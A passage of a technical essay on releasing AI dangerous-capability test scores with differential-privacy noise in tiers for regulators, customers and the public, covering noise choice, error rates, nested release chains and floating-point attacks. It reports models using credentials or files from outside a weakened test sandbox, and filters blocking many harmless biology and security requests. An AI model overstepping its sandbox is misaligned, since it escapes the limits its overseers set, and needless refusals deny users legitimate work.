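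Attribute privacy depends on assumptions about the data. Zhang and colleagues propose two efficient methods, one for data that are at least approximately Gaussian and one that relies on a known network of dependencies between attributes. If the developer underestimates the link between steps and success, it will add too little noise and may never find out. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (2022) takes a related approach that needs assumptions about distributions only for the sensitive properties. Even those could be hard to justify with one model and 200 results.

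Lin and colleagues measure summary statistic privacy by the chance that the best possible attacker guesses the secret to within a chosen tolerance. If the developer publishes only that the score is between 60% and 70%, and the attacker thinks every value in that range is equally likely, the attacker has a 20% chance of guessing to within 1 point. This measure is easy to explain to a board or a regulator, but it depends on what the attacker believed beforehand. An attacker who knows that a near-identical model scored 62% will have a better chance.

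Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure has no composition guarantee. If another recipient learns that the score is between 55% and 65%, the two can combine their ranges to get 60% to 65%, which doubles the chance of a correct guess to 40%. Nested noise avoids this within a single report, because each rougher figure is computed from the more accurate one alone and so adds no information to it, but later reports would still be a problem. *Statistic Maximal Leakage* (Wang, Lin and Fanti, 2024) proposes a measure that does satisfy composition. It measures how much a release adds to an attacker's prior knowledge of one specified secret.

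For one numerical score, metric privacy is the better choice. It needs no assumptions about the attacker's beliefs, and the developer can add up its privacy losses. Attribute privacy is worth its extra assumptions when the developer also publishes related statistics.

### Is a capability score private at all?

One could object that this misuses the idea of privacy. NIST (2025) describes differential privacy as a technology that "quantifies privacy risk to individuals when their information appears in a dataset." A list of 200 tasks contains no individuals. The public may also have a strong interest in knowing what a model can do, and a company that calls its secrecy "privacy" claims sympathy that should go to patients and trial participants.

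The mathematics is the same whatever the motive for hiding the data, because the inequality compares two datasets and a published output, and a record doesn't have to be a person. Researchers have deliberately applied it to organisations' secrets. Zhang and colleagues, for example, mention trade secrets and a drug company's results on how well a new drug works.

The justification for noise depends on the motive. Participants in the novice trial volunteered on stated terms, and noise can protect them while the public still gets the trial's findings. Noise on a capability score blurs the finding itself, which outsiders need in order to check the developer's safety claim. The developer therefore has to name a harm, other than its own embarrassment, that the precise score would make more likely, and explain how a rougher score would reduce it.

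The objection is right about the label, but it doesn't rule out the method. In public, the developer should call the figure "deliberately imprecise" and explain why, rather than call it "privacy-protected".

### Matching the protection to the harm

The developer should write down two situations that a recipient must not be able to tell apart, and protect the difference between them.

| Harm feared | Situations to keep indistinguishable | Protection | How to state the loss |
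|---|---|---|---|
| Someone learns whether the model can do one private task | Task solved or failed | Task level, with related tasks grouped | ε per task or group |
| Someone learns how a trial participant behaved or performed | One person's whole record replaced | Participant level | ε per person |
| Attackers use the score to pick a model | Two nearby scores | Metric privacy | ε per percentage point |
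| Another published statistic reveals the score | Pass rate above or below a chosen level | Attribute privacy | ε, with the assumed distributions |

If several rows apply to the same figure, the developer should calculate the noise for each and use the largest amount.

The choice also determines whether the developer needs tiers. If it only wants to hide the outcome of a single task, noise of 0.7 points is enough, and it could give the same noisy score to the regulator, the customers and the public. The example's noise levels of 3 and 6 points make sense only if the developer has good reason to hide the score itself.

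## Setting the precision of each tier

How much noise a developer should add to hide the exact score depends on what each recipient will do with the figure. A regulator may have to decide whether to investigate a model, while a customer may only want to know whether to add controls of its own. The developer should work out how often each recipient can tolerate being wrong and set the noise accordingly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, similarly recommends that evaluators settle the purpose of any evaluation first, because it affects how they score and report the results.

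### How often a noisy figure misleads

The model in the example scored 62%, 3 points below the threshold. A recipient who simply compares the noisy figure with 65% will reach the wrong conclusion whenever the noise adds more than 3 points. For the regulator, 3 points is three standard deviations of the noise, so this happens about 0.1% of the time. It happens to customers 16% of the time and to the public 31% of the time. A model that scored 68% would give the same error rates, but the errors would be missed crossings instead of false alarms.

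The developer can't use these percentages to choose the noise, because they depend on the secret score. If it used less noise whenever a result was close to the threshold, the announced standard deviation would reveal that the result was close. Before running the test, it should instead choose the smallest gap d that the recipient needs to detect and the highest error rate the recipient can accept. The largest usable standard deviation is then

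σ = d / z,

where z is the number of standard deviations that a bell curve exceeds at that error rate (1.64 for 5%, 3.09 for 0.1%). A regulator that can accept one error in a thousand at a gap of 3 points needs noise of no more than 0.97 points, which is close to the 1 point in the example.

| Tier | Standard deviation of noise | Wrong side of 65% when the score is 62% | Gap needed for a 5% error rate |
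|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 1 point | 0.1% | 1.6 points |
| Customers | 3 points | 16% | 4.9 points |
| Public | 6 points | 31% | 9.9 points |

No tier is reliable when the score is very close to the threshold. If the model had scored 64.5%, even the regulator's figure would fall on the wrong side of it 31% of the time. Recipients therefore need a third answer, "too close to call", and someone to ask when they get it, such as an outside reviewer who has the exact score.

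### What the two errors cost

The developer chooses its safeguards by applying its threshold to the exact score, so only the recipients make errors because of the noise.

After a false alarm, a regulator might demand safeguards that the model doesn't need and that get in the way of legitimate work. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, describes the filters on Claude Fable 5.2, the widely available version of Mythos 5.2. They block most biology research tasks, as well as security work such as penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system to find its weaknesses. An older model answers the blocked requests. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor, and Anthropic said its safeguards were just as robust. If so, many of the earlier blocks did little for safety. When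 Anthropic released the predecessor, it chose a wider safety margin for the cyber filters and acknowledged that they would continue to block some harmless requests.

The harm from a missed crossing is harder to estimate. The regulator might leave weak safeguards in place on a model that can help someone build a weapon, and it can't undo any harm that results. For most dangerous capabilities, a missed crossing is probably much worse than a false alarm.

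A recipient can allow for this by acting on some figures below the 65% threshold. If it considers a missed crossing nine times as bad as a false alarm, it should act whenever there is more than a 10% chance that the true score is above the threshold. With no other information about the score, it should therefore act on any figure above 63.7% in the regulator's tier, 61.2% in the customers' or 57.3% in the public's. Since the true score is 62%, the regulator would raise a false alarm 4% of the time, a customer 61% and a member of the public 78%. The more a recipient fears a missed crossing, the less useful a rough figure is to it, which is a good reason to put regulators in the most accurate tier.

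### The error already in the test

Even the exact 62% is only an estimate of how well the model does on tasks of this kind, because a different set of 200 tasks would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error of a pass rate s on n independent tasks:

SE = √(s(1 − s) / n).

A score of 62% on 200 tasks has a standard error of 3.4 percentage points. The added noise is independent of this sampling error, so the total standard error is the square root of the sum of their squares.

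| Tier | Noise | Total uncertainty | Chance of a figure above 65% if the model's underlying rate is 62% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | None | 3.4 points | 19% |
| Regulator | 1 point | 3.6 points | 20% |
| Customers | 3 points | 4.6 points | 26% |
| Public | 6 points | 6.9 points | 33% |

Removing the regulator's noise entirely would reduce the total uncertainty here only from 3.6 points to 3.4. A regulator that wants to know what the model can do should ask for a larger test instead, although it would take about 2,400 tasks to bring the sampling error down to 1 point. Running the same tasks repeatedly helps less. In one of Miller's examples, four attempts at each question halve the variance, but no number of attempts can remove more than two-thirds of it.

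The regulator might only want to check whether the developer followed its own rule, which applies to the score on these 200 tasks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the agency's 2026 guidance on evaluation statistics, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider range of similar questions. The choice of tasks adds no error to benchmark accuracy, so the 1 point of noise could be most of the regulator's uncertainty. A regulator enforcing the developer's rule therefore needs the exact score, while one judging the model's general ability can accept the noise.

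Related tasks make the test less precise than the formula implies. Miller found that on one reading test, where many questions shared a passage, the correct standard error was about three times the simple one. If the developer's 200 tasks covered 20 laboratory techniques with ten tasks each, and the model solved either all ten or none for each technique, the sampling error would be about 10.9 points. Total uncertainty would be 10.9 points for the regulator and 12.4 for the public. The public would then learn almost as much as the regulator about the model's general ability, though still less about its score on the test.

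Customers often want to compare two models, which is harder still. If both models take 200-task tests and each score gets its own 3 points of noise, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 6.4 points. A customer would need a gap of about 13 points to be confident, at the usual 95% level, that one model was better. Even without this noise, a 2-point gap is often within the sampling error on a test with a few thousand questions, as *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for such comparisons, points out. When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends comparing them question by question, which usually gives a more precise result. Customers can't do that here, because the developer keeps the individual results private.

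### Where fixed noise fails

Noise of 6 points is tolerable for a rate around 62% but can overwhelm a rate close to zero. In November 2026, Anthropic reported how often three models used credentials or files from outside a sandbox (a closed-off test environment) that it had deliberately weakened. According to Pogorelec, the rates were 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic published them without noise.

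If it had added the public tier's 6 points of noise to each rate, Mythos 5 would still have had the highest figure almost every time. The order of the other two would have been nearly random, with Mythos 5.2 looking worse than Opus 5.5 about 49% of the time. Readers would have lost little from this, since each of those two rates would already have a sampling error of about 1.2 points on a test of 200 scenarios. But the noise would also have hidden a more important change, such as a rise from 1% to 4%.

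The noisy figure for Mythos 5.2 would also have been negative about 30% of the time. The developer could replace negative figures with zero, which is post-processing and so does not weaken privacy. But this would bias the results, because it removes the low errors and keeps the high ones. A true rate of 3.1% would come out at 4.3% on average. A better option is to publish the negative figure with an explanation and cut off only the range at zero. For a figure of −2%, the developer could say that the true rate on the test is probably below 10%.

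The usual error bars are also too narrow for small tests, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) showed in simulations in *Position*. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. If a model fails every task, the standard formula gives an error of zero, as though the result were certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older method designed for proportions. For a model that solved none of 200 tasks, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 1.9%.

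Reducing the noise after seeing a low score would reveal that the score was low. Adding noise to the log-odds (the logarithm of successes divided by failures) doesn't help either. That scale spreads out rates near zero, so with 200 tasks and a standard correction for zero counts, going from no successes to one changes the log-odds about 50 times as much as going from 123 to 124. The noise has to be large enough to hide the largest possible step, which would make scores in the middle of the range useless.

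Developers can solve this in practice by setting the noise separately for each test before running it. If a developer expects rates of a few percent and wants the public to be able to notice a change of 3 percentage points, the noise should be about 1 point. That gives less protection, and a developer that can't accept this should reconsider publishing a number for that test.

### Choosing and explaining ε

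Once the developer has chosen the noise, the formula for ρ gives the privacy loss, but the developer still has to judge whether that loss is acceptable. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, argues that critics of differential privacy are unfair when they complain, as they often do, that nobody knows how to set ε. Privacy risk is hard to estimate in any particular setting, and every rigorous method has to deal with that. Cyffers considers the exact value of ε less important than its order of magnitude and what the guarantee covers. Apple, for instance, advertised a budget of 1 for its first system but allowed 16 per day, so the total soon became too large to mean much.

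The same ε can also describe very different situations. Cyffers gives the example of a 1965 survey method in which people toss coins before answering a sensitive yes-or-no question, so that 75% of the answers are true. This corresponds to an ε of about 1.1. If people were choosing among 3,790 emoji instead, the same ε would allow less than 0.1% of the answers to be true.

Cyffers also explains ε as a limit on how well an observer can test one hypothesis against another, which is easier to apply to the example. Suppose an observer wants to detect that a model scored 65% rather than 62%, and accepts a 5% chance of a false claim. The observer would succeed 91% of the time with the regulator's figure, 26% with the customers' and 13% with the public's. A board or a regulator can discuss these percentages without learning the theory.

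For specialists, Cyffers recommends converting other measures of privacy loss into ε and δ, where δ is a small allowance for cases where the ε limit fails. With δ at one in 100,000, the three tiers have ε values of about 2.5, 0.8 and 0.4 for the outcome of a single task.

Cyffers warns that if the purpose of a release is to reveal what the noise is supposed to protect, no choice of ε will make it both useful and private. This applies directly to capability scores because recipients want the score itself, so a small ε does not justify 6 points of noise. The warning applies less to individual tasks, because most recipients can use the overall score without knowing whether the model solved task 57.

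Developers could also learn from existing deployments of differential privacy. Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan proposed a public registry of these deployments, and the start-up Oblivious launched a prototype in September 2025, along with a proposal that NIST host it. Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025), in *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, designed a standard card for the entries, filled it in for 21 real deployments and tried the resulting registry with 16 practitioners. They were enthusiastic and based their choices for a new deployment on similar earlier ones, but worried about the effort and risk of making their own choices public.

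A developer of dangerous-capability tests would find no close precedent there, but could still use the card as a checklist. It covers the unit of protection, the privacy loss and the mechanism. Its most detailed version, for systems that answer analysts' queries, also covers whether the guarantee assumes that analysts won't collude. The developer should state whether a tiered release makes the same assumption about its recipients, even if only fixed figures are published.

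### What to publish with each figure

Each figure needs a label that gives the noise distribution, the sampling error and the tier. Miller suggests reporting the number of questions and the standard error beside every score, but doing this for a noisy score can cause a problem that is easy to miss.

The standard error depends on the score, so publishing its exact value could reveal the score. A standard error of 3.43 points on 200 tasks, for example, means the score was either 62% or 38%, and the noisy figure would usually show which. The developer should instead publish the largest standard error possible for a test of that size, which is 3.5 points for 200 independent tasks, or calculate the error from the noisy figure. An error adjusted for related tasks also depends on the private results, so it needs the same care.

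If the public's figure came out at 58%, the label could read as follows.

| Item | Label |
|---|---|
| Figure and tier | 58%, public tier; more accurate tiers exist |
| Noise | Gaussian, centred on zero, standard deviation 6 points |
| Test | 200 tasks, sampling error at most 3.5 points |
| 95% range for the score on these tasks | 46% to 70% |
| 95% range for the model's underlying rate | 44% to 72% |
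| Privacy loss | ρ = 0.0035 for the outcome of one task |

The developer should not add that the model is below the threshold, even if that is true, unless it has counted the statement as another release.

The tier matters most to someone who holds two figures. People naturally average two measurements of the same thing, which can help when the noise is independent. But if the developer made the public's figure by adding noise to the customers' figure, a simple average of the two has noise of about 4 points, compared with 3 for the customers' figure alone. The label should tell recipients to use the more accurate figure and ignore the other.

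## Producing every tier from one noisy draw

Once the developer has set a noise level for each tier, it adds noise to the test result to make the most accurate figure. To stop recipients from averaging the noise away, it then adds more noise to that figure to make the next most accurate one, and so on.

### The procedure for Gaussian noise

When independent Gaussian noises are added, their variances (squared standard deviations) also add. The three tiers have standard deviations of 1, 3 and 6 points, so their variances are 1, 9 and 36. The developer therefore needs to add noise with a variance of 8 to the regulator's result to produce the customers' result, and noise with a variance of 27 to the customers' result to produce the public one.

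1. Calculate the exact score, 62%.
2. Add Gaussian noise with variance 1. This is the regulator's figure.
3. Add new noise with variance 8 to the regulator's figure. This is the customers' figure.
4. Add new noise with variance 27 to the customers' figure. This is the public's figure.

One run might go as follows.

| Tier | Variance added | Total variance | Noise drawn at this step | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
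| Regulator | 1 | 1 | +0.6 | 62.6% |
| Customers | 8 | 9 | −3.9 | 58.7% |
| Public | 27 | 36 | −0.7 | 58.0% |

After step 2 the developer doesn't use the exact score again, so the two rougher figures are post-processing of the regulator's.

Everyone in a tier has to receive the same figure. If the developer instead added a separate draw of variance 8 to the regulator's figure for each customer, nine customers could average their figures and reduce the noise from 3 points to about 1.4. For the same reason, a customer who loses the figure and asks again should get the original one.

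### The procedure for Laplace noise

Laplace noise is harder to handle, because two Laplace draws don't add up to a Laplace draw. Koufogiannis and colleagues worked out a step that works for it. Let ε₁ be the privacy loss of the rougher figure and ε₂ that of the more accurate one.

- With probability (ε₁/ε₂)², pass on the more accurate figure unchanged.
- Otherwise, add Laplace noise at the full scale of the rougher tier.

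Customers have three times the regulator's noise, and hence a third of its ε, so they receive the regulator's figure unchanged with probability (1/3)² = 1/9. The public has twice the customers' noise, so it receives the customers' figure unchanged with probability (1/2)² = 1/4. This gives the required variances of 1 + 8/9 × 9 = 9 for customers and 9 + 3/4 × 36 = 36 for the public.

With Laplace noise, customers get the regulator's figure in one release out of nine, and all three tiers get the same number in one out of 36. Customers can't tell from their own figure when this has happened, and their noise still follows a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points. But a customer who paid for better information may be annoyed to see the same number in a public report. Gaussian noise avoids these matches and is easier to explain, but Laplace noise is better if the developer wants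 a guarantee in plain ε.

Koufogiannis and colleagues also point out that someone other than the data's owner can carry out this step, because it doesn't require the original data. A regulator could therefore produce the customers' figure from its own. But only one party should do this for each tier, since two parties would make two separate draws.

### When the rough figure comes first

A developer might publish the public figure when it launches a model and agree to give customers a better one months later. It can still produce the customers' figure, but now it needs the exact score again. With Gaussian noise, the rule is

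customers' figure = 1/4 × public figure + 3/4 × fresh figure,

where the fresh figure is the exact score plus new noise with variance 12. If the public figure was 58% and the fresh figure came out at 63%, customers would receive 61.75%.

The numbers come from a standard way of combining independent measurements, which weights each one by its precision (one divided by its variance). The public figure has a precision of 1/36, and the customers' figure must have a precision of 1/9. The fresh figure must supply the difference, 1/12, so its variance must be 12. The public figure supplies a quarter of the total precision, so it gets a quarter of the weight and the fresh figure gets the other three quarters. The variance of the result is (1/16) × 36 + (9/16) × 12 = 9, as required.

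Customers can then ignore the public figure, because it adds no information to their own. If the developer later adds a regulator, it repeats the step, adding 1/9 of the customers' figure to 8/9 of a fresh figure with variance 1.125. The three figures are then statistically related exactly as if the developer had started with the regulator.

A weighted average doesn't work as well for Laplace noise. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-tier Differential Private Query Release*, give the example of a developer that splits its privacy budget equally over several Laplace releases and averages them. The average of two releases has twice the variance of a single release that uses the whole budget, and the average of ten has ten times as much.

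Koufogiannis and colleagues avoid this loss with a rule that depends on how wrong the first figure was. In the example, a public figure of 58% is 4 points too low. The table shows where the customers' figure would then fall.

| Customers' figure | Probability |
|---|---|
| Exactly 58%, as before | 19% |
| Between 58% and the true 62% | 46% |
| Above 62% | 25% |
| Below 58% | 10% |

The rule is more likely to keep an accurate public figure than an inaccurate one. Customers would have received the public figure unchanged half the time if it had been exactly right, but less than 5% of the time if it had been 10 points off. Averaged over all possible public figures, the probability is 1/4, the same as when the customers' figure comes first.

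### Adding a tier later

Suppose the developer has released all three figures and now wants to give a group of outside researchers a fourth, with 2 points of noise (a variance of 4). Adding noise with variance 3 to the regulator's figure would give the researchers the right precision, but they and the customers would then hold two separately blurred copies of that figure. By combining their copies, the two groups could reduce the noise to about 1.8 points, less than either was meant to have.

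Andersson, Retschmeier and colleagues (2025), in *Private Lossless Multiple Release*, solve this by building the new figure from both of its neighbours:

researchers' figure = 5/8 × regulator's figure + 3/8 × customers' figure + noise with variance 1.875.

In the run above, the two figures were 62.6% and 58.7%. The developer takes their weighted average, 61.1%, and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points.

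The weights depend on where the new variance lies between the old ones. A variance of 4 is three-eighths of the way from 1 to 9, so the starting point is three-eighths of the way from the regulator's figure to the customers'. For a new variance v between a finer variance f and a rougher variance r, the general rule is:

- weight on the finer figure: (r − v) / (r − f)
- weight on the rougher figure: (v − f) / (r − f)
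- variance of the new noise: (r − v)(v − f) / (r − f)

The weighted average has a variance of 2.125, because both figures contain the regulator's noise. With the extra 1.875, the total is 4.

The developer can add tiers in any order, without knowing in advance which ones it will need. To add a tier between two existing ones, it uses only the figures on either side. Adding a tier less precise than the public figure is easier still, since the developer just adds noise to that figure. According to Andersson and colleagues, an earlier method for Gaussian noise had to keep track of how all past releases were correlated, which took more time and memory.

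For Laplace noise, Andersson and colleagues give a similar but more complicated rule. The new figure sometimes equals the regulator's, sometimes equals the customers', and otherwise comes from a distribution that depends on both. If the regulator and customers have identical figures, the new tier must get the same figure.

As a simpler alternative, Wang and colleagues suggest preparing many tiers in advance. The developer could generate a figure for every half-point of noise from 1 to 10 and release only the three it needs. A new recipient entitled to 2.3 points of noise would get the figure with 2.5. The recipient loses a little accuracy, but the developer is less likely to make a mistake months later, when the person who set up the system may have left.

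All these methods assume that the score itself stays the same. A re-test produces a new score, which needs separate treatment.

### What to keep, and what to keep secret

The developer can't add or improve a tier correctly unless it knows what it has already released. If it loses the records and draws independent noise, the new figure will add its full privacy loss to that of the earlier figures.

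| Record | Why the developer needs it | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Method and noise levels | Recipients need them to interpret their figures | Anyone |
| Each released figure, unrounded | To answer repeat requests and add tiers | Staff who run the release |
| Exact score | To produce a more accurate figure than any released so far | As few people as possible |
| Individual noise draws and random seeds | Not needed once the figures and exact score are on file | Nobody; delete them |

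The noise draws are as sensitive as the score, because anyone who knows that the public figure is 58.0% and that its total noise was −4.0 points can calculate the true 62%. A journalist who learned only that the last step subtracted 0.7 points could calculate the customers' 58.7% from the public figure. The seed, the starting number from which software generates its random draws, is sensitive too, because someone who has it can often reproduce all of them.

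The developer can also remove the exact score from the release system. Andersson and colleagues show that if the developer decides at the start which tier will be the most accurate, it can generate that tier's figure first, erase the score, and make every later figure from the stored one. Someone who broke into the system would then learn no more about the score than the regulator, who receives the most accurate figure. But the developer couldn't later offer anyone a more accurate figure without going back to the test results.

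The developer will still have a copy elsewhere, because it needs the score to apply its own threshold and to meet its legal duties to report results and keep records. Erasing the score from the release system therefore protects against a breach of that system, but not of the evaluation team's files.

### Which kinds of noise work

The chain works without loss only if the rougher noise has the same distribution as the finer noise plus independent extra noise. Andersson and colleagues call this condition a convolution preorder. Any family of noise distributions that satisfies it allows lossless releases in any order. Making the rougher noise larger does not guarantee the condition, because for some distributions no suitable extra noise exists.

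Wang and colleagues test the condition with characteristic functions. For noise X that is symmetric around zero, the characteristic function φ(t) is the average value of cos(tX). When independent noises are added, their characteristic functions multiply. The extra noise must therefore have the characteristic function

φ_extra(t) = φ_rougher(t) / φ_finer(t),

and the question is whether any real distribution has that function.

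For Laplace noise with scale b, φ(t) = 1/(1 + b²t²). The customers' scale is three times the regulator's, so the ratio is

(1 + b²t²) / (1 + 9b²t²) = 1/9 + 8/9 × 1/(1 + 9b²t²).

The characteristic function of zero noise is 1, and the last fraction is the characteristic function of Laplace noise at the customers' scale. The formula therefore describes adding nothing with probability 1/9 and adding that Laplace noise with probability 8/9, which is the rule of Koufogiannis and colleagues.

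| Noise | Possible values | Extra noise needed for a rougher tier |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Any number | Gaussian, with the difference in variance |
| Laplace | Any number | None with probability equal to the ratio of variances; otherwise Laplace at the rougher scale |
| Two-sided geometric | Whole numbers | None with probability equal to the ratio of variances; otherwise two-sided geometric at the rougher scale |
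| Skellam | Whole numbers | Skellam, with the difference in variance |
| Discrete Gaussian | Whole numbers | Does not exist in general |
| Staircase | Any number | Does not exist in general |

The two-sided geometric distribution is a whole-number version of the Laplace distribution, and Skellam noise is the difference between two Poisson-distributed counts. Andersson and colleagues add that Poisson noise also meets the condition. Poisson noise is never negative, so the developer would have to subtract its average to avoid inflating the scores.

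The discrete Gaussian gives each whole number a probability proportional to the height of a bell curve at that number. Wang and colleagues tried to turn discrete Gaussian noise with a scale parameter of 1 into noise with a parameter of 1.1 by adding more noise. They calculated the ratio of the two characteristic functions at four values of t and found that it failed a test that every characteristic function must pass. The extra noise would have to be a whole number, and their numbers imply that its probability of leaving a remainder of 2 when divided by 4 would be about −4.7%, which is impossible.

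The failure is even clearer for the staircase distribution. A characteristic function is an average of cosines, so it must lie between −1 and 1. When Wang and colleagues divided the function for ε = 1 by the one for ε = 2.8, the ratio was about −1.44 at one point.

These counterexamples show only that adding independent noise to the finer figure can't produce the exact rougher distribution. A developer can still use discrete Gaussian noise in a chain, adding an independent draw at each step. The customers' figure will still be post-processing of the regulator's, so the two gain nothing by colluding. However, the customers' total noise won't follow an exact discrete Gaussian distribution, and the developer will have to calculate its privacy loss separately.

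In 2015, Koufogiannis and colleagues conjectured that gradual release without any loss of accuracy is an intrinsic property of differential privacy and is possible for any query. The staircase result casts some doubt on this, because staircase noise is the most accurate choice for a single number under the ordinary definition. But it doesn't refute the conjecture, which only requires that releasing all the figures together causes no more privacy loss than releasing the most accurate one alone. Wang and colleagues ruled out the simplest way of correlating the figures, but another way might meet that requirement, so the general question remains open.

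### Whole-number counts

The developer's score is really a count, 124 tasks out of 200, and adding Gaussian noise to it produces figures such as 62.6% that no model could have scored. Whole-number noise avoids this. Two-sided geometric noise of k tasks has probability

(1 − p)/(1 + p) × p^|k|,

where p lies between 0 and 1 and larger values mean more noise. The example's noise levels of 1, 3 and 6 points are 2, 6 and 12 tasks. They correspond to p = 1/2, about 0.79 and 8/9. The chance of passing a figure down unchanged is again 1/9 and then 1/4.

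At p = 1/2, the regulator receives the exact count a third of the time, without knowing when. The privacy loss for one task is still only ε = 0.69, because a reported count of 124 is at most twice as likely when the true count is 124 as when it is 123 or 125.

*Universally Utility-Maximizing Privacy Mechanisms* (2008) proved that for a single count and a given ε, geometric noise is the best choice for every user, whatever they already believe and whichever errors they most want to avoid. Some users have to adjust the released figure, but they can do that themselves. Gupte (2010), in *Universally Optimal Privacy Mechanisms for Minimax Agents*, extended the result to cautious users who plan for the worst case. The paper also showed how to release a count at several privacy levels so that recipients gain nothing by colluding, which is the central idea of a tiered capability score.

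Geometric noise is only slightly more accurate than Laplace noise in the example. At the regulator's ε, its variance is 4 tasks², compared with about 4.2 for Laplace. The gap becomes large only when the noise is much smaller than one task. The main reason to use whole numbers here is that computers handle them exactly.

Skellam noise is another option for counts and behaves much like Gaussian noise. Wang and colleagues give a formula for its ε, but its tail probabilities fall too fast for any finite ε to hold, so a developer that uses it should state the loss as ε with a small δ.

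### Floating-point weaknesses

The proofs assume that the noise can take any real value. Computers usually store such numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, so some values can never occur, and which ones are missing can depend on the true score. In 2012 the cryptographer Ilya Mironov showed that an attacker can use these gaps in ordinary software for adding Laplace noise to tell neighbouring datasets apart. An attacker who sees every digit of a published figure may find that 124 solved tasks could have produced it and 123 could not, which breaks the guarantee.

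*Are We There Yet?* (2021) demonstrated a similar attack on Gaussian noise from NumPy, PyTorch and Go, which many programmers would use by default. *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (2026) lists several further attacks, along with weaknesses that an audit found in Apple's system. It also reports that much of the work on generating noise jointly between several parties still does not account for such attacks.

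Haney, Desfontaines and colleagues (2022), in *Precision-based attacks and interval refining*, found another weakness in three libraries written specifically for differential privacy: IBM's diffprivlib, SmartNoise Core and OpenDP. Floating-point numbers are more finely spaced near zero. If the true value is 0, the output is the noise itself, which may have very fine trailing digits that adding 1 would round away. With Laplace noise of scale 1, about a quarter of the outputs from a true value of 0 could not have come from a true value of 1. The libraries' developers acknowledged the problem when they learned of it in late 2021.

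For a capability test, this would matter most when a model solves no tasks or only one. A regulator with the full digits could sometimes be certain that the model had solved none, even though the noise is supposed to hide whether it solved none or one.

Haney and colleagues propose a fix called interval refining. The software starts with the whole range of possible outputs and repeatedly narrows it to a random part, until every value left would round to the same stored number. It then returns that number. The result has the same distribution as a perfect draw rounded once at the end, and it keeps the theoretical privacy guarantee. The software must centre the distribution on the true score from the start, because drawing noise around zero and then adding the score would bring the weakness back. Their Laplace version produced 30,000 draws a second, far more than a developer with three tiers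 would need.

The first step of a nested release matters most because it is the only one that uses the exact score. The later steps start from the regulator's figure, so a flaw in them can't reveal more about the score than that figure does. But such a flaw could still tell customers more than the developer intended. The trailing digits of the customers' figure, 58.7%, might narrow down the possible values of the regulator's figure, and customers would then know nearly as much as the regulator. The developer should therefore use safe arithmetic at every step.

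Whole-number noise is the simplest way to do this, and *Optimal Pure Differentially Private Sparse Histograms in Deterministic Linear Time* (2025) also describes it as one solution. But *Are We There Yet?* found that in software for discrete noise, including a Google library, the time taken to produce a draw is related to the size of the noise. This is a danger for a system that answers questions live, but it poses little risk to a developer that generates three figures privately and publishes them the next day.

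### Rounding and clamping

Developers often want to tidy a figure before releasing it, by rounding 62.6% to 63% or replacing a negative rate with zero (clamping). Andersson and colleagues show that if a developer builds the chain first and then tidies each tier's copy, the privacy loss of any group of figures is still no more than that of the best tier in the group. They call such a release "weakly lossless" because steps like clamping discard information.

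The weaker guarantee matters in one case, when the developer rounds the regulator's figure coarsely. Suppose it rounds the regulator's 62.6% to the nearest 10 points, so the regulator sees 60%, and gives customers 58.7% unrounded. The customers' figure can help the regulator work out its own unrounded figure. Together they could learn more than the regulator could from its rounded figure alone, but never more than they could from the unrounded 62.6%. If the developer rounded to the nearest whole point instead, the gain would be very small.

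The developer could instead round and clamp each figure before making the next one from it. A coalition would then gain nothing beyond its best member's copy, but any error from rounding or clamping would carry into later figures. The rounding error hardly matters, since rounding to a whole point adds only about 0.08 to the customers' variance of 9. Clamping is worse because it biases figures upward when rates are close to zero, and that bias would carry into the customers' and public's figures.

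A developer that uses whole-number noise and publishes negative figures as they are needs neither step, so it can keep the stronger guarantee.

### Results that don't fit the method

The chain works for numbers with added noise and for anything the developer calculates from them, such as a label of "above threshold" or "below threshold" for each tier. Koufogiannis and colleagues extended it to calculations done before adding the noise, as long as they are the same for every tier. If the researchers in the novice biology trial capped each participant's token use at 1 million for the regulator and 200,000 for the public before averaging, they would be publishing two different statistics, and the chain would not connect them.

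Choosing an item from a list is harder. A developer might want to name the field in which its model is most dangerous without giving any scores. The usual tools are the exponential mechanism, which picks an option at random but favours those with high scores, and report noisy max, which adds noise to every score and announces only which option came out highest. Andersson and colleagues write that nobody knows when the exponential mechanism allows lossless release at several tiers, and that no such method is known for report noisy max. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the number of possible combinations of answers, which grows exponentially with the number of tiers.

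The developer can get around this by running a separate chain for each field's score and, in each tier, naming the field with the highest noisy score. This choice is post-processing, so the guarantee holds. But the noise has to protect every score instead of just the name of the top field, which usually means adding more noise. The tiers may also get different answers, so the regulator might be told that the model is most dangerous in virology and the public that it is most dangerous in chemistry.

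This problem is partly solved for surveys in which participants randomise their own answers before submitting them. In one such method, each person reports a random set of possible answers that is more likely than chance to include the true one. The best size for the set depends on the privacy level, so a set that suits one tier may not suit the next. Wang and colleagues approximate the best size for each tier by preparing a series of sets and giving each tier the nearest suitable one. In simulations with randomly chosen privacy levels, their improved version kept the error within about 1.4 times the lowest possible. A researcher could use this method to ask trial participants whether they had broken the rules, and give a regulator a more accurate count than the public gets.

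## Testing whether a coalition learns more than its best member

When a developer builds its figures in a chain, a coalition should know no more about the score than its best-informed member. A short proof shows that this holds for one fixed score. But the proof depends on how the developer made each figure, and an easy mistake can let customers average away much of their noise.

### Why rougher figures add nothing

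In the example run, the regulator received 62.6%, customers 58.7% and the public 58.0%. Suppose the regulator, a customer and a journalist pool these figures.

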